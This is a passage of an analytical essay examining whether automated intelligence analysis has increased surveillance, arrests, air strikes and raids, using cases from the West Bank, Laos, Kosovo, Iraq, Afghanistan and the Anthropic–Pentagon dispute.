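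The large model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Smaller models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and picking out people who expressed anger at the occupation. Previously, a commander in the West Bank who knew no Arabic had to wait for one of the unit's language centres to supply the material. With the models, commanders could read the intercepts directly and choose suspects from a growing list. Relying on translators had been slower, but it meant that someone who understood what the speaker meant had seen every intercept before it reached a commander.

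Intelligence sources said that the models, together with the mass surveillance, had made arrests significantly more frequent. They gave no figures, and the war that began in October 2023 would probably have raised arrests in the West Bank anyway. One source also mentioned a different cause: "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month". If a commander sets a quota, the commander decides how many people soldiers arrest, and the software makes that number easier to reach and perhaps easier to raise. The Israeli military replied only in general terms, saying that professionals supervise its use of technological tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

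### Microsoft's partial cut-off

Microsoft at first said it had no information about what Unit 8200 kept in its cloud. After the August 2025 reports, it examined its own business records but not the stored data, which it treated as the customer's private content. On 25 September, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had found evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's account. The evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

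Smith, Microsoft's president, confirmed that the ministry used the storage but could not confirm what was in it. But Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, cited people familiar with the matter who said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the archive of calls broke its terms of service. The Israeli military had said in August that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with what Smith found in the company's accounts.

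Microsoft's cut-off may have moved the archive without shrinking it. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that Unit 8200 quickly moved the data out of the Netherlands after the first article, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to questions about it. A supplier can make such a collection more expensive to keep, but an agency already willing to pay more than its own servers would have cost is unlikely to give it up for that reason.

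### Drone video that nobody had time to watch

The American military, by contrast, multiplied its drone cameras while people still did nearly all the watching. The Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones took about sixteen years to fly their first million hours and about two and a half more to fly their second, which they completed in October 2013. The New York Times reported in *Military Is Awash in Data From Drones* (2010) that Air Force drones had recorded about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007. Software could not yet reliably find trucks or armed men in the footage.

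Automated analysis therefore cannot have caused this growth. The drones were useful without it because soldiers wanted to see what was behind the next wall, and live video showed them immediately. The recordings were largely a by-product. An intercepted phone call between strangers has no such immediate use, which may be why the two kinds of collection developed differently.

The shortage of analysts got worse as drone cameras improved. In 2010 General James Cartwright, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a Predator needed 19 analysts. He said a single drone with Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that films an area the size of a town, would need 2,000. No air force was going to hire on that scale, so the backlog of footage became an argument for automation. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 largely to deal with that backlog.

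In this case, more collection led to automation. The influence may also have run the other way, since it is hard to see why anyone would buy a camera that needs 2,000 analysts without expecting software to take over most of the watching. If planners expected this, the prospect of automation encouraged collection before the software worked. But the published figures on flight hours and staffing can't establish what the buyers expected, and the demand for live pictures is enough to explain most of the growth.

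### Bought data and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An agency can also buy data that companies have already gathered. Many phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden's office, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it bought location data that included phones in the United States, and said it did not need a warrant to do so. In December 2023, the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, confirmed to Wyden that the agency bought some records of Americans' internet traffic, which included metadata but not content.

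Records of people's locations and web browsing are tedious to use. Someone has to work out that a phone that is at one address overnight and another during the day belongs to a particular nurse, and then connect the nurse to a list of websites and a political meeting. A language model with access to the right databases could do much of this for many people at once.

That possibility became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations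 without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble these scattered details into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. He said it was asking only to use the models for all lawful purposes. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

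Parnell's promise to stay within the law did not address Amodei's concern, because the law appears to permit what Amodei was worried about. The Pentagon also had a reasonable objection, since in a democracy legislators would normally decide what the military may do with purchased data, and a software supplier has no obvious claim to that role.

The dispute is weak evidence that AI increases collection. The Defense Intelligence Agency was buying location data before language models could do this sort of work, and no public figures show whether purchases have risen since. Amodei's argument is a forecast about records that agencies already hold or can easily buy. Unit 8200's archive makes that forecast more plausible but doesn't prove it for the United States.

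OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic lost its place, and published amended terms a few days later. The terms rule out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government has bought. That suggests the Pentagon could accept a limit on purchased data after all. But the terms cover only intentional surveillance, and a bulk purchase aimed at foreigners can still contain the records of many Americans.

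## Automated sensing in Laos and the search for targets in Kosovo

A military can count its own strikes more easily than the calls it intercepts. In Laos, from 1968 to the early 1970s, the United States Air Force used computers and air-dropped sensors to find trucks, and its bombing increased several times over. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO also bombed more as the war went on, although analysts still prepared targets largely by hand and could not supply as many as commanders wanted. Only the campaign in Laos had automated sensing, so other factors must also be able to increase strikes.

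### From a passing truck to an air strike

North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the mountains of Laos. By 1966 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that bombing North Vietnam was doing much to stop this traffic. A group of university scientists known as the Jasons told him that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's operations in the South. They proposed detecting supply trucks electronically and attacking them on the trail instead. The resulting system, called Igloo White, began operating in late 1967 (*Igloo White*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004).

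Aircraft dropped the sensors along suspected roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three of each string would survive the fall. Acoustic sensors came down by parachute, hung in the trees and picked up sound through a microphone. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground like darts, leaving only an antenna that looked like a weed, and detected vibration. Their radio signals were too weak to reach a distant base, so aircraft circled above the trail day and night and relayed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. The unit that ran the centre had about 400 Air Force staff. Two IBM computers matched each signal to the place where its sensor had landed.

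A string of sensors could show where a convoy was heading. Suppose the sensors are 660 feet apart, a typical spacing in 1969, and the first truck sets one off every 30 seconds. The truck is travelling at 15 miles an hour and will be two miles further on in eight minutes. Analysts usually passed such a finding to an airborne command post, which looked for an aircraft to send. In a technique called Commando Bolt, the centre radioed the place and time directly to fighter-bombers. The crews often attacked without seeing the trucks, scattering small bombs over the area where the convoy should have been.

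Surveillance equipment such as sensors and computers cost $1.68 billion, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005). Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft cost another $450 million, and running the system cost about $200 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a network of some 20,000 sensors, but Nalty puts the number in the field at about 700 in the dry season of 1969–70 and just over 800 a year later. The 20,000 figure is probably a running total, because the batteries lasted only a few weeks and crews had to keep dropping replacements. They dropped nearly 3,400 sensors in six months of 1968, according to *Igloo White*, an internal Air Force study (Caine, 1970).

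The system soon produced more detections than people could use. During the siege of Khe Sanh, an American base in South Vietnam, in early 1968, analysts could not even log all the signals, many of which came from American bombs and shells. Caine reports that from the end of March the centre passed on only significant groups of trucks. In the 1969–70 season, apart from Commando Bolt, it sent the airborne command post only about 4 percent of the truck movements it processed. The command post relayed about an eighth of those to a pilot, or roughly one in 200 of the total. The centre later began radioing crews directly, and by the spring of 1971 it was passing on about 30 percent. Many of the rest went unused because no aircraft was nearby or the nearest one was already busy.

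### Counting trucks

The Air Force ran Commando Hunt, its campaign against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, in seasons. Most of the traffic on the trail moved in the dry months. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Dry season | Strike sorties a day | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 425 | about 6,000 |
| 1969–70 | 318 | about 10,000 |
| 1970–71 | 400 | about 20,000 |

Claims more than tripled in two years while the number of sorties fell slightly. Some of the increase reflected real improvement in finding and hitting trucks. The AC-130, a transport plane fitted with guns, infrared sensors and low-light television, accounted for about three-fifths of the claims in 1970–71. But Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that AC-130 crews mostly found their own targets. The published figures do not separate the trucks that aircraft destroyed because of Igloo White from the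 rest.

Part of the increase also came from how crews counted. Tilford (1991), a retired Air Force officer, explains in his critical history *Setup* that a direct hit from the AC-130's 40-millimetre gun automatically counted as a truck destroyed, and a shell landing within a few metres counted as a truck damaged. In 1971 the Air Force tested these rules by firing at trucks on a range in South Vietnam. Direct hits often did only superficial damage, and near misses hardly ever flattened a tyre. Analysts then lowered the season's total from about 16,000 destroyed and 4,700 damaged to 11,000 destroyed and 8,000 damaged.

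The revised total was still implausible, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that North Vietnam had only about 6,000 trucks in the whole country. Many American officials privately discounted the Air Force's claims by 30 percent, which would leave about 14,000 of the original 20,000. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent, leaving about 5,000. The lower figure is closer to other evidence, including an estimate that 6,000 trucks entered Laos that season and a CIA report, cited by Tilford, that North Vietnam ordered no more than 6,000 for 1972.

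Neither discount was based on a count of wrecks. In 1969–70, reconnaissance aircraft tried to photograph most of 4,747 claimed kills, and analysts could confirm only 171. Some of the missing wrecks may have been under trees, or the North Vietnamese may have dragged them there, and some crews had reported the wrong position. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that North Vietnam had imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. Mark took this as a reason not to dismiss the claims outright, though not as proof. Nalty is more doubtful about this comparison, since Hanoi may have ordered trucks for its 1972 offensive rather than to replace losses.

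The North Vietnamese also worked to corrupt the count. They built truck parks full of wooden and canvas vehicles and put cans of fuel inside wrecked trucks so that strikes would start convincing fires. After the 1971 test, a truck had to burn or explode before an AC-130 crew could call it destroyed. That rule excluded superficial hits, but a wreck with a can of fuel in it would still have counted. The North Vietnamese also drove animals along the trail to mislead the sensors, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool a type that detected people by smell. Wind, thunder and frogs set off other sensors. Some of the voices that analysts heard through the microphones were radio interference from the Saigon police. Nobody knows how many strikes these false signals prompted.

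Analysts then used the claims to calculate things that nobody could observe. In the first Commando Hunt season, Nalty writes, they counted 2.09 tons of supplies lost for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each one damaged, even if the truck was returning empty. They subtracted the total from the cargo they believed had entered Laos and concluded that only 18 percent of it had reached South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who ran an office that analysed the war for the Pentagon, later suggested that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail had arrived. The Air Force also calculated that its strikes had killed 20,723 people that season. It multiplied the bombs dropped on each kind of target by the deaths each bomb was likely to cause, then added an assumed 5 percent of the soldiers passing through. Nalty calls this "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Air Force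 soon gave it up.

The truck count lasted much longer. At first, intelligence staff estimated North Vietnam's remaining trucks by subtracting losses from imports. They lost interest in that figure after realising that the Soviet Union and eastern Europe could build about 50,000 trucks a month. From then on they compared trucks destroyed with trucks sighted, and Nalty says the campaign became open-ended. Unlike the remaining stock, which could run out, the total destroyed could always rise, so the new measure gave no natural point at which to stop. Each improvement in detection also added to the sightings against which the next season would be judged.

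Seventh Air Force, the headquarters that ran the campaign, showed the running total at its daily briefings. Tilford argues that compiling such figures became an end in itself and replaced strategy, and calls this "production line warfare". The CIA made a similar objection at the time, dismissing the "numbers game" and holding that the only proper measure was how much fighting the enemy could sustain in South Vietnam. By that standard the campaign failed in the spring of 1972, when North Vietnam invaded with tanks. Some of them had come down the trail without setting off an alarm that anyone recognised.

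Tilford's argument explains why the campaign continued better than it explains the campaign's size. If the truck count had driven the number of strikes, sorties should have risen with the claims, but the table shows that they did not. President Nixon also had a separate reason to continue the bombing, which was supposed to prevent a large attack while American troops withdrew from South Vietnam.

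### Why the bombing of Laos increased

The timing suggests that the increase in sorties over Laos came from the bombing halt in North Vietnam rather than from the sensors. The sensors had been working for almost a year when President Johnson ordered the halt on 1 November 1968. The next day, sorties into the Commando Hunt area doubled. According to Nalty, the halt allowed the United States to send another 480 aircraft a day against the trail, raising the average to 620, which implies about 140 a day before the halt. The 620 is higher than any figure in the table, probably because it includes more than strike flights. In June 1969, American aircraft flew five times as many sorties over southern Laos as in June 1968.

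Northern Laos can serve as a comparison because it lay outside the main sensor network. American aircraft there mostly supported Laotian government troops and Hmong guerrillas. Tilford reports that after November 1968 there were "plenty of planes and bombs" for Laos and that operations in the north grew as well. The comparison is imperfect because a communist offensive that year also increased the need for air support in the north, but it suggests that the number of strikes could rise without Igloo White once aircraft were available.

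The target value test gives a similar result. The American embassy in Laos, which controlled where aircraft could bomb, declared some stretches of road free-fire zones so that fewer fighters would return to base still carrying bombs. By 1970–71, if no trucks appeared while a Commando Bolt aircraft was waiting, the crew bombed a fixed target from that day's list instead. Controllers also ordered strikes on places where supplies might be hidden and continued them if something exploded. One per cent of the sorties against truck parks and storage areas produced two-thirds of the explosions that crews reported there. Additional targets were therefore worth much less than the best ones, as Dupuit's reasoning would predict. But crews bombed these weaker targets because their aircraft were already in the air and loaded, not because cheaper analysis had made the targets worth bombing.

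Nothing in the staffing suggests that the Air Force used the sensors to save labour. The surveillance centre's 400 people were additional staff, as were the crews of 17 or 18 on each early relay aircraft. Pilots in light planes kept searching the trail by eye, and teams working for the CIA kept watching the roads. After the first season, Seventh Air Force surveyed crews, controllers and staff about what had most influenced their planning. Visual reconnaissance came first with 56 percent, and the sensor network second with 27 percent.

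The sensors may still have influenced where the aircraft were sent. Most trucks moved at night under trees, and Nalty judges that without the sensors, the gunships and the laser-guided bombs, air power could hardly have contested the traffic. McNamara had wanted the system partly as a substitute for bombing the North, so when the halt came the Air Force already had a plan and a control centre for its spare aircraft. Commanders might otherwise have sent more of them to South Vietnam or sent some home. The halt best explains the date and size of the increase, and Igloo White helps to explain why so much of it fell on the roads of southern Laos. In the bottleneck formula's terms, strike capacity rose first and the search for targets expanded to use it.

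### Two thousand targets for Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. Many allied leaders expected Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to give in within days. NATO had started with only about 200 targets and needed more when he held out.

Developing each target was slow, and even after the usual analysis and legal review, allied governments could object to sensitive ones. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, pressed the staff to produce about 2,000 targets. This was a goal for output, set without first finding 2,000 places whose destruction would make Milosevic withdraw, and some of the officers who had to fill the list considered the number arbitrary. When the war ended after 78 days, NATO had struck roughly 900 targets.

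In Laos the Air Force counted what it claimed to have destroyed, whereas in Kosovo a goal for the number of targets was set before the targets had been identified. Such a goal can increase activity even if analysis stays as slow and expensive as before, because every office that might nominate a target is expected to do so. It resembles the West Bank commander's arrest quota, except that in Kosovo there was little software to help meet it.

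Judged by the four tests, automation played almost no part in the expansion of the bombing. No new system for analysing intelligence came into use shortly before the target list grew. The effort drew in people who did not usually nominate targets, so more labour went into analysis. As the weeks passed, NATO moved from air defences and barracks to bridges, factories, the ruling party's headquarters and the state broadcaster. Allied leaders had decided to put pressure on the government in Belgrade, and for that purpose a television station might rank above another barracks, so the shift does not necessarily mean that the targets became less valuable. NATO also roughly tripled its aircraft during the campaign, to about 1,000, and the weather improved in May, both of which are strong alternative explanations for the expansion.

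### The Chinese embassy

On the night of 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at. The CIA had nominated the building, believing it was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought and sold arms. The CIA did not normally nominate individual buildings, and this was the only target of the campaign that it nominated on its own.

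George Tenet, the agency's director, explained the error to the House intelligence committee on 22 July 1999. Staff had the directorate's street address but no map that marked the building. An officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby parallel streets, a method soldiers learn for finding their way across country. Tenet said the method was unsuitable for aiming a bomb because it gives only an approximate location. The directorate was about 300 metres from the building that was bombed.

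Tenet described two further failures. The databases that should have warned planners about the embassy still listed it at an address it had left in 1996, although American diplomats had visited the new one, and none of the later reviews at the CIA or in the military caught either mistake. Satellite pictures did not help because nothing visible from above identified the building as an embassy. American officials also acknowledged that part of the military's check had been circular, because reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry that came from the same nomination.

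The analysis was manual, and several people looked at the result before the aircraft took off. Another reviewer with the same database would probably have approved it too. The process lacked a second source, such as a diplomat who had been to the embassy or an analyst who had worked out the directorate's location independently. Software could have compared more records faster, but it would have reached the same wrong answer if every record gave the embassy's old address.

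Tenet blamed the method and the databases and did not say that Clark's goal had caused the error, but the goal plausibly contributed. The agency had little practice in nominating buildings as targets, and it did so while commanders were asking for more. Tenet also told the committee that database upkeep had suffered because the workforce was stretched thin. Analysts who are searching for new targets have less time to correct the addresses of buildings that nobody intends to bomb, such as embassies.

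One intelligence officer suspected before the strike that the building was not the directorate and raised the matter informally with military staff in Europe, but the warning did not lead anyone to stop the mission. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The Chinese government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

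## More data and more raids in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2004–2011

In 1999, NATO's analysts could not prepare targets as fast as commanders wanted. American special operations forces in Iraq had the same problem a few years later, and overcame it partly by using intelligence from each raid to choose the next target. They carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. The NSA then built a system to store and search phone records and calls from the Baghdad area, and later installed it in Afghanistan, where night raids also multiplied.

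### How one raid led to the next

The United States had designed its counterterrorism force in Iraq, Task Force 714, for rare missions such as rescuing hostages. Its soldiers could win almost any firefight but learned little from the houses they raided. They put captured phones, computers and papers into sandbags or rubbish bags and sent them to headquarters in Baghdad. In Brookings' *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013), the transcript of a public interview, General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2003, recalled finding a room stacked with these bags. Staff went through some of them weeks later and probably never went through many of the others.

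The task force reorganised its work around a cycle called find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate. Faint and Harris (2012), in *F3EAD*, draw on their experience as American officers to explain the steps. Finding means getting a starting point for collection, such as a name or a house. Fixing means establishing where the target is at a particular time, and finishing usually means capturing or killing the target. Soldiers and specialists then exploit the raid by examining phones, papers and equipment and questioning prisoners. Analysts work out what the results mean for future operations and disseminate their findings to other units and agencies. In the hypothetical farmhouse raid, the lorry driver's phone might contain the number of a man in the next village, and the cycle would start again with him.

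Faint and Harris treat exploitation as the main effort because it leads to the next target, whereas older methods gave priority to the attack. In keeping with this, Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008) prefer capturing people to killing them in *Employing ISR*, an article on aerial surveillance, since a prisoner can explain how the organisation works. Michael Flynn had been the task force's intelligence chief.

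Suppose each raid produces, on average, k leads that analysts turn into another raid while the information is still good. Ten initial raids then lead to 10k more, and the nth follow-up round consists of 10kⁿ raids. If k is 0.8, ten raids lead to eight, then to about six, and the raids end after about 50 in total. If k is 1.2, ten raids lead to 12, then to about 14, and the tenth follow-up round consists of about 62.

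Faster analysis raises k even if soldiers bring back the same material from each raid. Suppose the material from a typical raid contains clues to five other people, and the clues go stale within days. If staff can follow up a tenth of the clues in time, k is 0.5 and the chain of raids dies out. Following up three-tenths raises k to 1.5, and the chain grows.

Growth also depends on how long each round takes. In 2003, McChrystal said, it could take two weeks to get from one target to the next. By 2006 his teams could raid three places in a night, including two they had known nothing about when the night began. Even at one round every two weeks, two years allow 52 rounds, so a k of only about 1.06 would have been enough to turn 18 raids a month into 300.

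In practice, k would not stay constant. Informants and intercepted calls supplied many leads without any raid, and different raids often produced the same names. Growth also stops when the force runs out of helicopters, soldiers or people to look for. More troublingly, a raid on the wrong house can still contribute to k, because that family also has phones and relatives.

### From 18 raids a month to 300

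The NSA's new system cannot have caused this increase, because it arrived too late. NSA slides from June 2006, reproduced in The Intercept's *RT10 Overview* (2015), show that the agency planned to switch on an early version that August. According to The Intercept's *Mission Creep*, the system reached Baghdad in early 2007. By then, the task force was already carrying out 300 raids a month.

McChrystal identified analysis as the bottleneck. The soldiers who carried out the raids were excellent from the start, he said: "The problem was understanding what we got and driving that into more targets." The task force dealt with that problem mainly through people, aircraft and office arrangements. Previously, one organisation found a target, another followed it and a third raided the house, and each handover caused delays and lost information. McChrystal brought staff from the CIA, the NSA and other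 agencies into shared operations rooms. Flynn and colleagues credit this arrangement with letting the force act within minutes of spotting someone.

Aircraft helped forces find targets and raid them. Flynn and colleagues recommend keeping three aircraft over the same target around the clock, and report that the search for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of aerial surveillance. Live video also reduced the number of people needed for a raid. In a traditional raid, about 20 people entered the target and 100 guarded the surroundings or provided other support. Once commanders could watch the surroundings from above, they could send only the 20, so the same 120 people could raid six places. If every raid had shrunk this much, that would explain a sixfold increase in raids but leave a further increase of nearly threefold unexplained.

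Task Force 714 therefore offers good evidence that faster analysis can lead to more raids, but only weak evidence that software made the analysis faster. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on what commanders want. McChrystal planned to capture or kill al-Qaeda's mid-level organisers faster than the group could replace them, so he could use every additional lead. His headquarters responded to greater efficiency by doing more, like the Scottish iron trade and unlike Jevons's householder.

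Raids also became a way of collecting intelligence. "Operations were something we did to get more intelligence", McChrystal said, and he thought there was little point in raiding a house if nobody could question the prisoners properly afterwards. As the task force got better at using information, its officers wanted more of it. In 2008, Flynn and colleagues called for the fleet of aircraft carrying video cameras and listening equipment to grow "by orders of magnitude". This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that data and analysis are complements, although the units competing for the same few aircraft would have asked for more anyway.

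### The fall in violence

Officers who wanted this tempo of raids could cite the decline in violence that followed. Shultz (2018) reports in *The Irreducible Minimum* that violent incidents in Iraq peaked at nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007 and fell below 200 a week by the end of 2009. American military deaths fell from 904 in 2007 to 149 in 2009. McChrystal also said that as the task force carried out more raids, it more often found the person it was looking for.

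Shultz, who interviewed the task force's leaders, writes that they judged their effect by tracking what a bomb-making group produced, raiding it until production fell, watching how long it took to recover and then raiding it again. Prisoners' accounts and the group's communications also suggested that it was weakening. These measures are reasonable, but they come from the people who planned the raids.

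The sequence of events makes it hard to credit the raids alone for the fall in violence. Violence kept rising for about a year after the task force reached 300 raids a month, and fell only after several other things had changed. The United States sent another 30,000 troops in 2007. General David Petraeus, who took command of the coalition that February, moved soldiers out of large bases and into neighbourhoods, with 77 additional posts in the Baghdad area alone. Petraeus said in Small Wars Journal's *Reflections on the "Counterinsurgency Decade"* that killing and capturing insurgents could not by itself end an insurgency of that size.

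Sunni tribes also turned against al-Qaeda in a movement called the Awakening, whose armed groups eventually had more than 90,000 members. In Anbar province, where the movement began, weekly incidents fell from 450 in early January 2007 to about 150 four months later. Shultz quotes research concluding that without the Awakening, violence at the end of the troop surge would still have been at its mid-2006 level. He credits the raids together with the extra troops, the new strategy and the tribes, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

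Task Force 714 kept up about 300 raids a month into 2009, but later that year it was carrying out only two or three a night, or 60 to 90 a month. The pace fell as al-Qaeda in Iraq became less active and the Americans handed missions to Iraqi forces. This decline is evidence against Keith Dear's warning, in a reader's comment on Faint and Harris's article, that the method's ability to feed itself lets it "run and run even as it under-delivers".

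Al-Qaeda in Iraq recovered after the Americans left in 2011, renamed itself the Islamic State and took Mosul. Shultz attributes the recovery to the Iraqi government's sectarian policies and to the withdrawal. McChrystal had thought the group could return if the political causes of the war remained.

### The Real Time Regional Gateway

The NSA's system for Iraq was first called RT10 and later the Real Time Regional Gateway. Before it, the agency sent intercepts from Iraq to the United States for processing. The connection could not carry everything, so equipment first filtered out data that did not match a known target. The slides of June 2006 listed other shortcomings, including slow searches, much manual work and an inability to "work targets in volume".

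The NSA's solution was to store and process the data in Iraq. To cover Baghdad, the designers wanted room for 100 million call records, 1 million voice recordings and 100 million internet records a day. If each recording lasted five minutes, about forty analysts would need a year to listen to one day's recordings. James Heath, the science adviser to the NSA's director, told colleagues that algorithms would now search data the agency used to discard because it had no link to a known target. The Intercept quotes him as saying this could "reveal new targets of interest".

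Here an agency's own staff gave automated analysis as a reason to keep more data, which is much more direct evidence of a link than the growth of the NSA's implants. However, the daily volumes were a design requirement, so the system may have received a different amount. The agency might also have kept more data only because local storage avoided the slow connection to the United States.

The software automated several tasks that analysts had done by hand. An analyst on the other side of the world used to work out where someone slept by searching phone records for certain events at certain times. The Gateway calculated likely sleeping places for every target in advance. It also looked for people who travelled with a target, and showed the results as coloured areas on satellite pictures. Other software indexed the sounds in recorded calls and compared each new call with 1,000 stored voices,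 so that linguists could start with the most promising calls. According to the slides, this would make better use of the linguists' time but "does not replace linguists".

One Iraqi the NSA was hunting took his phone apart whenever he went home, so analysts tracked his wife's phone instead and noticed that she travelled to south Baghdad at weekends to join him. Soldiers raided the place the Gateway had identified. The method worked because the agency had records of someone who was not a suspect, and it could not have known beforehand which relatives' records it would need.

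The Afghan version was running by July 2008. Norway, Denmark and other allies supplied it with records from devices that trick nearby phones into connecting by imitating a phone mast. The NSA gave its closest partners warnings of attacks and access to the system's data in return for sharing their own records almost immediately. This gave allies with troops in danger a strong reason to collect more than they needed themselves. Six European countries passed on 259 million phone records in the 30 days to 8 January 2013. Norway's defence minister later said that his country had no control over how others used its data but required them to respect international law.

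The NSA increased its staff in the region while it was using the system. SIDtoday's *What Are the Latest SIGINT Developments in Iraq and Afghanistan?* (2009), an interview on the agency's internal news site, puts the number of employees deployed there at more than 430, about two and a half times as many as in 2007. The number in Afghanistan had doubled in a year, from 88 to over 180. According to Rick Ledgett, the agency's former deputy director, the NSA sent 5,000 people to Iraq and 8,000 to Afghanistan over the course of the wars. The colonel interviewed in 2009 also said that the Gateway had greatly increased what analysts in the region could do. Britain's signals-intelligence agency likewise expected "huge productivity gains for analysts", according to The Intercept's *GCHQ Summary of RTRG* (2019).

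If both agencies were right that each analyst was doing more, total analysis must have grown considerably faster than the staff. By the staffing test, this is the clearest case so far of an agency using automation to expand its work. But the wars also increased the need for analysts, so the Gateway may not be the reason the NSA sent more of them.

### From Baghdad to the Mexican border

In February 2008, before the Afghan version was working, American drug-enforcement officials at a meeting in Texas requested up to $10 million to install the system at an intelligence centre in El Paso. The NSA's site in San Antonio began using it in June 2010 against drug cartels and people smugglers along the border. Analysts there studied the movements of three members of a cartel "hit squad", much as analysts had studied the Iraqi's wife, and an August 2010 document records the capture of two of them.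 By 2012 the NSA had 11 such systems around the world and could also run the software on two submarines.

This fits Dupuit's point about new uses. The NSA had already paid to develop the Gateway, so another installation cost much less than the first and could be worthwhile for a less urgent purpose than war. The border site also needed data, and in 2012 the NSA began supplying it with records from major internet lines inside and outside the United States, after filtering out countries of no interest. Those records made up 85 percent of what the site took in but only 60 percent of the hits on its targets, so they were less useful on average than the records it had before.

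### Night raids in Afghanistan

According to an internal NSA presentation, the Gateway played a key role in 90 percent of the operations that resulted from signals intelligence in Afghanistan in 2011. The presentation lists 2,270 capture or kill operations, 6,534 "enemies killed in action" and 1,117 detainees.

The NSA did not define "enemy" in the presentation or mention operations that killed or captured the wrong people. The omission matters because, according to other leaked documents that The Intercept had published, the military labelled men of fighting age who died in drone strikes as enemies unless it had information to the contrary. The tally also includes nearly six deaths for every prisoner. The method's advocates preferred prisoners, so this ratio suggests that the deaths include some from air strikes or ordinary battles in which the Gateway helped. A key role could mean anything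 from naming the target to confirming an address, so the tally cannot show how many of these operations would have happened without the Gateway.

Night raids rose steeply in the same years. Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office's *The Cost of Kill/Capture* (2011) estimates a fivefold increase between February 2009 and December 2010. Over roughly the next three months, the NATO-led force, ISAF, conducted 1,700 night raids, about 19 a night. At that rate it would have conducted nearly 7,000 in a year, three times the number of operations in the NSA's tally, so the NSA and ISAF were probably counting different things.

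The timing fits the Gateway as a cause better in Afghanistan than in Iraq, since the Afghan system was working before raids began to increase. But McChrystal, who favored raids, took command in Afghanistan in 2009. *McChrystal's Support for Raids Belies New Image* (2010), from the news agency Inter Press Service, cites a rise from 20 raids in May 2009 to 90 in November. McChrystal approved the increase, and his spokesman acknowledged that the number of raids reflected the general's guidance. The United States also sent more troops in 2010 and moved surveillance aircraft and listening equipment from Iraq to Afghanistan.

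There is no good comparison group within Afghanistan, because no part of the country is known to have had all the other changes without the Gateway. The nearest substitute is Iraq, where McChrystal's methods and additional aircraft had raised the number of raids almost seventeenfold before the Gateway existed. The task force's rate did not rise further after the NSA installed the Gateway there, either because raiding capacity had become the new limit or because McChrystal had as many raids as he wanted. The same methods and additional aircraft could therefore have produced a fivefold increase in Afghanistan without the Gateway, although the software probably made that pace easier to sustain.

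### Who the additional raids reached

If militaries pursue more targets because analysis has become easier, the average target should become less important. In Iraq, the task force moved from a short list of leaders to mid-level organisers. McChrystal had decided that the organisers mattered more, because al-Qaeda could replace a leader and carry on. The shift is therefore weak evidence of such a decline.

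The Afghan evidence is stronger. The American television series FRONTLINE reported that the campaign had first targeted senior leaders but increasingly targeted mid-level fighters, whom the Taliban could easily replace. One military official told Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office that Afghanistan no longer had enough mid- and high-level commanders to justify 20 raids a night. Other officers disagreed, saying the Taliban were quickly appointing new commanders.

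Raids also reached people who were not fighters. Soldiers detained Afghans because they had fed or sheltered the Taliban, often under threat, or because they might know something. An American officer who had helped review and authorise raids explained that when soldiers could not catch the man they were after, they took someone who knew him. Detaining such people is a logical way to keep k above 1. But Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office point out that someone who merely has information remains a civilian under international humanitarian law, and a military raid may not target them.

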